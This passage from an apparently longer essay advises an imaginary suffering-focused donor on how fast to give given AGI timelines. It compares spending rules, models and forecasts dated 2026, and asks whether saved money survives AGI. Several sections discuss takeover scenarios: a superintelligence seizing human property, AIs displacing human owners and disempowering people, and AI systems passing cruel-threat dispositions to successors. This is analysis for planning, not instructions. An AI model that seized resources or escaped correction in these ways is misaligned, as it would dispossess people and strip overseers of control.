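20q + (1 − q) / (1 − 0.95(1 − h)).

If the annual chance of AGI (h) is 20 percent, slow reform beats fast relief when the chance that a reform survives AGI (q) is above about 5 percent. Even if AGI were certain to arrive next year, that threshold would rise only to 21 percent, or 25 percent for a reform that takes years to start. A donor who thinks reforms have a one-in-three chance of surviving AGI should keep funding them however short her timelines are.

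Lizka and West would put q near zero unless someone can give a specific reason why a reform would last. Lewis Bollard, who funds campaigns for farmed animals, challenged this in the comments on their review. He described six possible worlds in 2050 and asked whether McDonald's would still keep its cage-free pledge. In three of them the pledge no longer matters, because there are no physical humans left, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the others, McDonald's survives a radical change, AGI turns out to be no bigger than the internet, or nobody builds AGI. He saw no obvious reason to think the first three more likely than the others.

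Dickens gave 65 percent to a world without physical humans, 15 percent to one in which food has changed completely and 15 percent to no AGI at all, leaving at most 5 percent for worlds in which a pledge survives AGI. He argued that people a thousand years ago could not have imagined McDonald's, and that a decade of very fast progress might bring as much change. Someone who thought Bollard's five worlds with AGI equally likely would put q at 40 percent, which is above the 21 percent threshold, while Dickens's estimate falls below it. Michael St Jules, another commenter, thought Dickens was underrating habit, because most of the same people would still be alive after ten years, but none after a thousand.

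Bollard shows that a pledge could survive, but the donor also needs it to spare hens who would otherwise be in cages. West points out that companies already feel justified in abandoning their promises when egg prices rise 40 percent, and that automated farming might replace cages with something more profitable and perhaps crueller. St Jules adds that if AI makes people very rich, they may pay for cage-free eggs without any campaign. So q is well below the chance that McDonald's and its pledge still exist.

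Laws may last longer than pledges. A commenter on Šimčikas's estimate cited a study by Zach Groff of more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected. Passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. The data come from a century without AGI, and Šimčikas worried more that production would move to countries without such laws. Long-lasting rules can also do harm. West gave the example of a right for every being to keep its genetic structure intact, which sounds good for animals but could prevent anyone from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain.

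If the imaginary donor puts the yearly chance of AGI above about 5 percent and expects AGI to end her ability to help, she should give her money for present suffering now. Shrimp stunners or work on overdue cage-free pledges would suit her better than reforms that take a decade to begin. If she puts the yearly chance above roughly 16 percent, she should move towards relief that works within months, such as morphine through a charity that can already deliver it, unless she thinks reforms have a fair chance of surviving AGI.

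## How fast to spend when the date of AGI is unknown

A donor can use a threshold, such as a 5 percent yearly chance of AGI, to decide whether to start giving, but not how much to give each year. For that, she needs a spending schedule, which sets the share of her fund to give away each year. Dickens published a simple way to calculate one in May 2026. An older, much more complex model covers all AI safety funders.

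### Equal gifts until an unknown date

Dickens made his money at a tech startup and now earns little, so his donor-advised fund may hold most of what he will ever give. He assumes that money is useless after AGI and that, if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. He chose an even rate because early gifts can have compounding effects, later ones benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

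If AGI were five years away, he would give 20 percent of the original fund each year, and if it were ten years away, 10 percent. If the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money into each plan, giving 15 percent a year for the first five years and 5 percent a year for the next five.

The same reasoning works for any number of dates. Let p(T) be the chance that AGI arrives in year T. The share of the original fund to give in year t is then

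share in year t = sum of p(T)/T over all T ≥ t.

In effect, the donor divides her money into pots, one for each possible AGI date, in proportion to the probability of each date. She then spends each pot evenly up to its date. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in three years, 40 percent in seven and 30 percent in twenty-five. Each year, the pots pay out 0.30/3 = 10 percent, 0.40/7 = 5.7 percent and 0.30/25 = 1.2 percent of her original money. She therefore gives 16.9 percent a year for the first three years, 6.9 percent for the next four and 1.2 percent for the last eighteen.

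The first year's share is the average of 1/T, which depends mostly on the near dates, so uncertainty tends to raise it. A donor who was sure of seven years would give 14.3 percent at first, while the donor in the example, whose median is also seven years, gives 16.9 percent. Dickens ran the calculation with two smooth distributions that also had a seven-year median, and for both he got a share of about 20 percent at first and less each year after that. If every possible date were twice as far away, the first gift would be half as large.

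A donor who is this cautious may leave some of the money unspent. If AGI arrives in year three of the example, $49,000 of the donor's $100,000 is still in the fund.

Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, because the forecast changes over time, if only because AGI hasn't arrived yet. In the example, a donor who reapplies the rule each year to the remaining money gives $16,900, then $19,000, then $25,200, although she has learned nothing new. By the end of year three she has given 61 percent of the fund, instead of the 51 percent she would have given without recalculating. The jumps are this large only because the example uses three exact dates, but they show that the rule doesn't define a single consistent plan.

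Dickens left out investment returns, but they make little difference at the 5 percent he assumes. If each pot grows at 5 percent and still pays equal yearly amounts, the first gift in the example rises from 16.9 to 19.1 percent. Higher returns raise the first gift here because the rule keeps the yearly gifts equal, though they would normally be a reason to wait. Peter McCluskey commented on the post that his own giving depends a good deal on his expectation that other people's donations will grow. That would be a reason to give more at the start than under the rule.

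### How much the donor's own spending matters

Dickens doesn't derive his rule from a goal such as doing the most expected good, but it can be compared with schedules that are derived from one. Suppose a gift helps only if AGI hasn't arrived yet, savings earn no returns, and donors learn nothing by waiting. If the good done in a year is the square root of the money spent, the best gift in each year is proportional to the square of the chance that AGI is still to come. In the example, that chance is 1 for three years, then 0.7 for four, then 0.3. If the good done is the logarithm of the money, so that returns to spending diminish faster, the best gift is proportional to the chance itself.

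| Schedule | Years 1–3 | Years 4–7 | Years 8–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's rule | 16.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| Square-root returns | 15.2% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Logarithmic returns | 8.9% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Constant returns | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

Dickens's rule is close to the best plan for a donor whose impact grows with the square root of her spending. But for a donor with only $100,000, returns diminish much more slowly. If her returns are constant, she should give everything in the first three years, split however she likes, unless she expects later dollars to do more good. Spreading a small fund over decades makes sense mainly because it lets her keep learning.

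In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), an earlier attempt at the question, Dickens favored much slower spending. For a median AGI date of around 2050, he found a peak spending rate of 3 percent a year. A ten-year median raised the peak only to 5 percent, and with a hundred-year median the best plan was to spend nothing for fifty years.

The two models differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether money left over after AGI has value. In 2021 Dickens supposed that if AGI turned out friendly, donors could still do good with whatever they had left. In an earlier draft, he had assumed leftover money was worthless, and the optimal share to spend each decade was far larger, sometimes everything. He thought that draft made the question trivial, since donors with only one thing to spend money on will obviously spend a lot on it. The 2026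 rule again treats leftover money as worthless, so anyone who rejects that assumption should give less than 20 percent at first.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, and can buy research or influence. Research means knowledge of how to make AGI safe and the people who have it. Influence means the ability to get that knowledge used, for example through contacts at AI companies or policy.

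The model follows three quantities: money M, research R and influence I. Each year the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence. With the central guesses filled in, the equations are

dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending make returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 percent more research that year, so spreading the money over time achieves more. Research goes out of date slowly, at 3 percent a year, but influence halves in under three years without new spending. Existing influence also makes it easier to gain more. The factor c measures how much influence a dollar buys as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and let it eventually fall to as little as 0.02.

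Research and influence combine into "preparedness", and the chance of success, Q, is an S-shaped function of it. The first efforts achieve little, the middle stretch achieves a lot, and beyond that extra work adds almost nothing. The funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t and d is a discount rate of 2 percent for other catastrophes. No formula gives the best schedule, so a computer searches for it and may miss it. The gains below are therefore minimums.

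The table gives the average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence indefinitely. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25, 10 and 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
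| 2030 | 25% (38% better) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that the actual rate is at most 3 percent, and about the same for s-risk work on AI. Spending only investment returns did 5 to 15 percent worse than the best schedule in most cases.

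In the hard cases, the best spending rate is the fastest if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve, since a funder at its flat bottom has to build up a great deal of preparedness before any of it counts. With decades available, she can save first and build preparedness later, but with eight years she has to start building at once. The bracketed figures also show that perfect timing is worth least when the problem is hard, even for a median of 2030, where the hard case has the fastest spending.

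These numbers date from October 2022, and one input was out of date a month later, when FTX collapsed. The model assumed $4 billion for AI risk and growth of 20 percent a year, slowing later. Both were based on the wealth of effective altruism's donors, estimated at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Without his fortune, past growth would have been about 6 or 7 percent a year. In a test with slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending. When nearly all the inputs varied at random, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, so the case for spending 35 percent is much weaker than the case for 5 percent.

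Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning before AGI raised spending in this model, whereas in Cook's model of present relief, the chance of a year's notice is a reason to hold some money back. Cook and Corlouer suspect that last-minute money works like a larger budget, which lets spending reach the steep part of the curve. They expected money to buy little research at that stage, since only a few people inside AI companies might be able to do it.

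The imaginary donor controls only a small share of the field's money, so she can use a schedule for the whole field to decide which way to push total spending. If the field should spend 10 percent a year but spends 3, her best contribution is to give everything now, because spending 10 percent of her own fund each year would barely change the field's rate. If other funders are spending too fast, she should save everything. Dickens's rule provides a schedule for her own fund but doesn't include what other funders are doing.

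In a second model from the same paper, a community can either build up its capacity, which includes skills, trust and contacts as well as money, or use it up on work that helps immediately. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, it was best to use up no more than about 3 percent a year, and with a median of 2030, between 5 and 10 percent. On this view, as on Cotton-Barratt's, a grant that CLR or CRS spends on training is still a form of saving, so a donor can give her money away quickly while the field as a whole goes on building capacity.

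### What a better forecast is worth

The schedules depend heavily on timelines, so a donor might want to study timelines before giving anything. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much the single funder would gain from this, using a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast, then became certain of the short one and changed her spending to match, did about 40 percent better, judged by the short forecast. Switching from the short forecast to the medium one improved her results by about 20 percent.

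Those gains come from correcting a complete mistake. When the funder's confidence in either forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, she gained little or nothing by changing her schedule. Near fifty-fifty, even a move from 40 to 60 percent made changing it hardly worthwhile. In the hard version of the problem, the worst error was to be sure of short timelines and turn out wrong, because the funder had then spent money she needed later. Cook also thought that actual spending was too low even for the medium forecast, and that pushing for more was therefore right under either forecast.

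Cook has called AGI timelines his main crux in the debate over patience. If he thought AGI was less likely than not to arrive this century, he would almost certainly want the community to spend less than it does. He also suggests that donors who disagree could trade. A patient donor would give this year's money to a cause the impatient donor chooses, and the impatient donor would later give to a cause the patient one chooses. Each donor's chosen cause would then get money when that donor thinks it matters most, but the patient donor has to trust the other to pay years later.

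Under Dickens's rule, the first gift is much more sensitive to the probability of AGI arriving soon than to the probability of it arriving late. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from seven years to twenty-five lowers the first gift from a $100,000 fund by about $1,000, while moving them from seven years to one raises it by about $8,600. The donor can therefore ignore most arguments about whether AGI will take 25 years or 50, but evidence about the next two or three years is important.

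### Forecasts at the end of 2026

There has been a lot of such evidence lately. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

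The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates sharply in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

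FutureSearch, which tracks how named forecasters change their minds, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI dates later during 2025, but in 2026 their dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier forecasts again. A donor who had planned her giving around either set of dates would have had to change her plan within a year.

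Others expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) said 2047. They answered in April and May, before METR's findings. *Situational awareness, a two year scorecard* lists several forecasts in between, including medians of 2040 from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers and 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026. The definitions differ, so some of the spread isn't real disagreement.

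Recent history counts against the later AGI dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. That is a short record, and people who are wrong about the next eighteen months can still be right about the next twenty years. Still, it would be strange to base a spending plan only on the forecasters who have recently been least accurate.

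The table applies Dickens's rule to the imaginary donor under each forecast. The first three rows assume the same proportional spread that gave Dickens 20 percent at a seven-year median. The last row is calculated differently, because the rule adds any probability assigned to the coming year to that year's gift in full.

| Forecast | What it says | First gift from $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | median 2050 | about $6,000 |
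| Survey of AI researchers | median 2040 | about $10,000 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | median 2033 | about $20,000 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | at least $35,000–$65,000 |

The rule also makes forecasts easy to combine, because a donor can average the gifts they imply. A donor who put equal weight on the expert panel and on an even chance of AGI before 2028 would give at least $28,000 in the first year. For a median AGI date of 2030, Cook and Corlouer's model gave a spending rate of 25 to 35 percent of the fund a year. That date was eight years away when they wrote, about as far off as Metaculus's 2033 is now.

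METR's result affects the donor's first gift in the same way. If all remaining progress toward AGI takes half as long as she had assumed, every possible AGI date is half as far off and her first gift doubles. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as she had assumed, the gift rises by 40 percent. She shouldn't apply this adjustment to a forecast that already includes the acceleration, such as the AI Futures Project's.

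Deliberate slowdowns could push the dates back, though the waiting periods proposed so far would do little. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research, and its chief executive has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research carries on with the previous model. Delaying every date in the three-date example by 126 days, the effect of a 60-day wait, lowers the first gift only from 16.9 to 15.6 percent. An international agreement could matter far more, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for one that would delay superintelligence by many years. A donor who thinks such a deal has a real chance has a reason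 to keep some money for a much longer wait.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about plans in general in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Dickens's schedule avoids both problems reasonably well, since it spends quickly at first and always keeps some money back. Giving everything in 2027 avoids the second problem only if the money pays for something that lasts, such as a researcher's training.

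### When the aim is fewer s-risks

Both schedules were designed for donors who want AGI to go well, and several things change if the donor wants to prevent vast suffering instead. Cook and Corlouer say that users can define success as they like, including as the prevention of s-risks caused by AI. The low probability of an s-risk matters when she chooses between causes, but it doesn't change how fast she should spend. Suppose full preparedness would cut the chance of an s-risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, whereas in the original model it raises the chance of success from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. If the curve relating preparedness to success has the same shape, every schedule achieves a hundredth as much, so the best schedule is still the best.

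The shape may well differ, however. A single success-or-failure outcome suits extinction better than suffering, which can be a thousand or a billion times worse in one bad future than in another. The donor would need to replace the chance of success with the expected amount of suffering prevented. The paper says a fuller model should include near misses, which could be decisive for her. An AI that is almost aligned with human values might keep many beings alive in terrible conditions, whereas a completely indifferent one would leave nobody to suffer. Additional general AI safety work could then increase expected suffering over part of the curve. A model in which preparedness always helps can't represent that. No spending schedule fixes the problem, so she has to choose work that targets s-risks directly.

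The model also starts with far more money. It begins with $4 billion, whereas CLR and CRS together asked for about $600,000. When Cook and Corlouer gave their funder a tenth of the money, the best plan was to save first and reach the steep part of the curve later. That plan suits a tiny field less well than it might seem, because saving takes years that the donor may not have, and the plan assumes that nothing useful happens at the bottom of the curve. One more researcher is a large addition to a field with about a dozen staff, so steeply diminishing returns to each year's spending describe it poorly.

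The authors say the model's biggest weakness is that it includes only research paid for by the funder it describes. Universities and AI companies also do safety research, which may make the funder's own unnecessary. This omission has become a serious problem for applying the model to AI safety. It is a much smaller problem for s-risks, which hardly anyone else studies, so in this respect the model fits suffering-focused donors better than its intended audience.

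Finally, the date that matters to her is the last one on which her money can still change how much suffering there will be, and that may not be the date of AGI. Mowshowitz lists several milestones that people call timelines, and the closest to this date is his "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. It could fall before AGI or years after it, depending partly on whether money stays useful. In the three-date example, the first gift falls from 16.9 to 8.1 percent if the point comes five years after AGI, and rises to 22.9 percent if it comes a year before.

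### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

The schedules so far weight each date only by how likely it is. A donor should also ask how much good her money could do if that date is right. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines for this reason. The commenter thinks short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to design work for a world that has changed little.

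Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that neglect and danger matter, but argues that people overlook other considerations. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If automation comes later, altruists have more time to build up money, people and understanding before the critical period. Progress after automation is also likely to be slower in those worlds, which gives institutions more time to respond.

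The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers estimated this separately. Both found that the future would be most valuable if automation comes in 2035. Their estimates were 29 and 54 percent higher than for 2027, and 93 and 58 percent higher than for 2045. In the 2027 case they worried most about a few people seizing power, and in the 2045 case about authoritarian countries having more influence. They don't trust the numbers much, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured 2027. They concluded that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away, and that work to improve a future without takeover has the most if AGI is more than ten years away.

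These multipliers don't carry over to a suffering-focused donor, because they measure the chance of a nearly ideal future. She cares how much suffering she can prevent, and a future can fall far short of ideal without containing much suffering. Her aims are closer to Forethought's second kind of work, which includes keeping malevolent or reckless people from gaining sole power. That is a reason to focus on longer timelines. But Forethought notes that the AI safety community has unusually close ties to the leading AI companies today, and that niche concerns such as the sentience of digital minds would get less attention if governments or Chinese companies took over. CLR hopes to persuade AI companies to adopt its bargaining proposals, which depends on the same kind of access, and this is a reason to act while that access lasts.

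Forethought argues that people who can do the work themselves should focus on the early end of the two-to-ten-year range, while funders should focus on the later end because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. The imaginary donor doesn't have this problem with $100,000. If CLR or CRS has a suitable candidate waiting, her money can be put to use within months, so her position is more like that of people who can do the work themselves.

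A donor can easily add leverage to Dickens's rule by multiplying the probability of each date by how much a dollar would achieve if AGI arrived then, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the three-date example, doubling the weight of the 25-year date lowers the first gift from 16.9 to 13.9 percent, and doubling the weight of the three-year date raises it to 20.7 percent. Nobody can say with confidence whether the adjustment should raise or lower the first gift, so a donor loses little by leaving it out.

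Having more leverage if AGI comes late isn't automatically a reason to save, either. Forethought points out that some of the work whose benefits come late has to start early, and that a research community built for short timelines can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. Cook and Corlouer found only a few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it comes late. These cases required that the problem be hard but solvable within a few decades, that other catastrophes be unlikely, and that influence stay affordable or not matter much.

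Under Dickens's rule, the imaginary donor with a seven-year median would give about $20,000 in the first year and recalculate before each later gift. If she shares the AI Futures Project's new forecast, she would give at least $35,000 to $65,000 in 2027. If she also agrees with Cook that the field spends too slowly, she has no reason to spread the money over her own timeline and should give all $100,000 as fast as the charities can use it well.

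## What saved money could buy after transformative AI

Dickens's schedule treats any money unspent when AGI arrives as worthless. If he is wrong, a donor who follows it gives too much too soon. A biologist who posts as ScienceMon raised the same issue in February 2025, in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*. ScienceMon reasoned that if superintelligence came soon, giving aggressively to global health now made sense whether it went horribly or wonderfully. In the first case they wouldn't be around to help anyone in 2040, and in the second nobody would need much help.

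Caleb Maresca, of New York University's economics department, replied that if AI displaces almost all human labour, people's wealth after AGI may depend mostly on what they owned before it. Billions could be out of work with no savings, while a donor who had invested would have far more to give. Maresca added that AGI could go well for people without going well for animals.

Cook's pessimism about money rested on two guesses. He thought AGI would most likely lead to humans losing power or dying out, and he expected most of the good outcomes to be strange. If, for example, a superintelligence ran the world according to what humanity would want on reflection, he couldn't say how it would treat anyone's savings.

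Jackson Wagner thought Maresca's "neo-feudal" future was too specific to plan around, and divided the years ahead into three periods. Today much AI work is neglected, but it is hard to tell which of it matters. In a transition period that follows, AI about as capable as people would remake the economy while ordinary people could still influence the result. Donors would then have more money and a clearer view of what to fund, but so would everyone else. After that, the future might be settled. Wagner favoured spending while the future can still be changed, for example on lobbying to get AI-developed medicines to poor countries quickly, which would help patients and might set a good precedent.

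MacAskill proposes holding money for the intelligence explosion, which falls in Wagner's middle period. Whether money is worth keeping after that is a separate dispute. It matters more to a suffering-focused donor than to ScienceMon, because human extinction or human prosperity would end the need for lung medicine, but animals or digital minds could still suffer in either case.

### Who would own the capital

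L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that money will be far more effective at getting results than it is now. Today rich people struggle to buy talent, because it is rare, hard to judge and often not for sale. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded, and Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. A top-quality AI that does research could be copied, so anyone who could pay for the computing could have one.

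A shortage of mentors now limits s-risk research. AI that could do this research would end that shortage, because a donor with access to it could buy the work of a thousand researchers without training any of them. However, people with opposite aims could buy the same kind of work, and the s-risk research would help only if someone could still act on it.

L Rudolf L's main worry is that people without capital will lose their leverage over states and companies, and that whoever holds power when transformative AI arrives will keep it permanently. The essay therefore advises readers to attempt something ambitious now, while the values of the future are still unsettled, and doesn't recommend hoarding.

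Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why ownership might become so important. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, that check on inequality disappears and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Wealth then concentrates among those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts that spend slowly to gain a growing share. American law makes foundations pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow a fund earning many times as much.

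Patient philanthropy is most promising in this case, but a fund of $100,000 is badly placed to benefit because many fast-growing companies stay private and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If a large investor earned 30 percent a year and the imaginary donor earned 20, her fund would grow sixfold in ten years, but its size relative to the large investor's would fall by more than half. Trammell and Patel advise people who start small to take unusually large risks, and say that these people will probably go bust.

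Maresca has modelled the race to own capital before AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI replaces all human labour at an unknown date, and that each household then receives AI workers according to its wealth:

household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more. If λ is 2, a household with a tenth of the average capital gets at most a hundredth of the average share. Maresca thinks λ may be well above 1, which would be bad for small savers.

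With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race, because people want higher returns for lending money that could have secured them AI workers. But since everyone saves more, nobody gains a larger share. This assumes that all households have the same expectations. Maresca notes that most real households probably don't expect transformative AI, so a donor who starts saving before they do might still gain a larger share.

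Beren Millidge doubts that today's owners of capital would keep their position. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them to the landowning aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. They lost their dominance within one or two hundred years, because most of the new wealth was in factories and railways, which they didn't understand well. Today's investors have a similar problem, because an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

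Some of the new wealth always goes to newcomers, who after AGI might be AIs acting on their own behalf. If existing owners keep 99 percent of their share of wealth in each economic generation, that share takes 69 generations to halve. If they keep half, less than 1 percent of their original share is left after seven generations. Millidge thinks they usually keep less than half. Faster growth makes each generation shorter.

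One commenter disputed the analogy, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Ottoman caliphate. A better objection came from a commenter who supposed that people find a way to align AI without making it less competitive. The owners' AIs would then be as clever as any rival and loyal to them, as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists who wanted only to enrich them. Millidge's argument is much weaker in that case, though a small donor would still lose ground to larger human investors.

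### Whether property rights would survive

Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on people still being the main owners of capital and on someone enforcing their claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, lists several unstated assumptions of this kind, including that people survive, that they can still make sensible decisions when AI far outthinks them, and that property claims hold at any scale. Jan Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, observes that a property right is often a row in a database, which a state will enforce if it is able and willing to. He also calculates that if an argument needs ten assumptions and each is 60 percent likely, all ten hold in 0.6 percent of cases.

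That figure is too pessimistic about saved money because it comes from treating the assumptions as independent. If people keep control of AI, they are also more likely to survive, own property and have working courts.

*On Owning Galaxies*, another reply from 2026, argues that a donor's claim fails whether or not alignment succeeds. A superintelligence with its own goals would take what it wanted, as the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold. One that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

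In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a possibility between these two. AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and a superintelligence that followed one might go on serving its users and obeying the law. A CEO who tried to rewrite the specification for personal gain would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. The people in charge would mostly be rich and keen to protect the current order, and nobody would have time to replace it, so money could keep its value.

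Another commenter answered that most shareholders have no say over an AI's values, so a few executives would decide which property rights survived. A third thought that AIs might respect human property for their own protection. In a model from evolutionary biology, animals that leave a territory to whoever got there first do better than those that always fight or always yield. An AI that seized human property might weaken a similar rule that it relied on in dealing with other AIs. *On Owning Galaxies* replies that AIs could follow such a rule among themselves without extending it to humans.

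Alexander calls his scenario one of many. It gives a donor reason to think her money might survive, but she shouldn't treat it as the default, because it requires alignment to succeed in one particular way.

### Four ways saved money can fail

**The donor is dead or dispossessed.** If AI kills everyone, it might leave no minds behind, or it might settle space and create digital minds that suffer. Saved money can't help those minds, though earlier research might have prevented their suffering by changing how people built the AI. If someone seizes the fund while people and animals live on, the suffering the donor meant to relieve may continue. Someone could seize it without violence. The discussion *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* includes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complex that the others lose out through due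 process.

**Goods are so abundant that money adds nothing.** Donors who had saved to relieve human poverty would then have no use for the money, but this would be a good outcome. In L Rudolf L's example, American billionaires give 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before that was enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000, which would take four years if the economy doubled every three months.

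Someone would still have to choose to share the wealth. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways governments could do this, from paying a basic income to giving each citizen shares. They note that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so such payments might continue when nobody's labour is worth much. Trammell and Ho would not rely on robot owners' generosity, since a single shock could end it.

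All these government schemes would pay people, not hens or digital minds, and cheap production could greatly increase the numbers of both. If these beings suffered because nobody bothered to help, abundance would make saved money more useful, since a little of it could buy a lot of AI labour to design a remedy and campaign for it. Cheap labour would help much less if they suffered because someone powerful wanted them to.

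**Wealth might no longer bring power.** Millidge expects many people to live in great comfort while AIs make the important decisions. Investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know more and can act faster, and AI managers would widen that gap. L Rudolf L seems to disagree, expecting money to buy more results than ever. Both could be right if money could buy anything within the existing rules but couldn't change them. A donor might then be able to pay for an animal sanctuary but not to stop someone else from running cruel simulations. This would be the worst failure for a donor worried about s-risks, because she could still be rich but able to do almost nothing about vast suffering, which money could have prevented only if spent before the rules were fixed.

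**The donor's share of wealth shrinks if other people's wealth grows faster than hers.** How much this matters depends on what she wants to buy. Suppose her fund grows 100-fold while everyone else's wealth grows 1,000-fold. If the cost of stunning a shrimp stays the same, she can spare 100 times as many shrimps a painful death. But if she is competing with other people to influence a law, she has a tenth of her former influence. Today her $100,000 is a large gift in the tiny s-risk field. After AGI she would be competing for influence with everyone who still had money, including new donors and people who had never thought about AI but owned shares. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, L Rudolf L's argument implies that everyone will have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. Her share would then stay the same, but it would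 still be tiny.

So saved money is more likely to be useful for buying relief directly than for affecting decisions that other people are also trying to influence. Most proposals for reducing s-risks involve such decisions, some of which will come much earlier than others.

### When the chances to reduce s-risks close

The chance to influence the dispositions that developers train into early AI systems will probably disappear first. CLR's work on malicious behaviour and on bargaining between AIs falls into this category. Alexander doesn't expect there to be much time to change the approach to alignment after AI resembles a good remote worker and before it becomes superintelligent. Developers may also use each generation of AI to train the next, which could pass on dispositions such as a tendency to make cruel threats. If the systems remain correctable, the chance lasts longer, but then the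 few people who control them decide what to correct. A donor who wants to affect these dispositions has to fund the research early enough for researchers to finish it before AGI.

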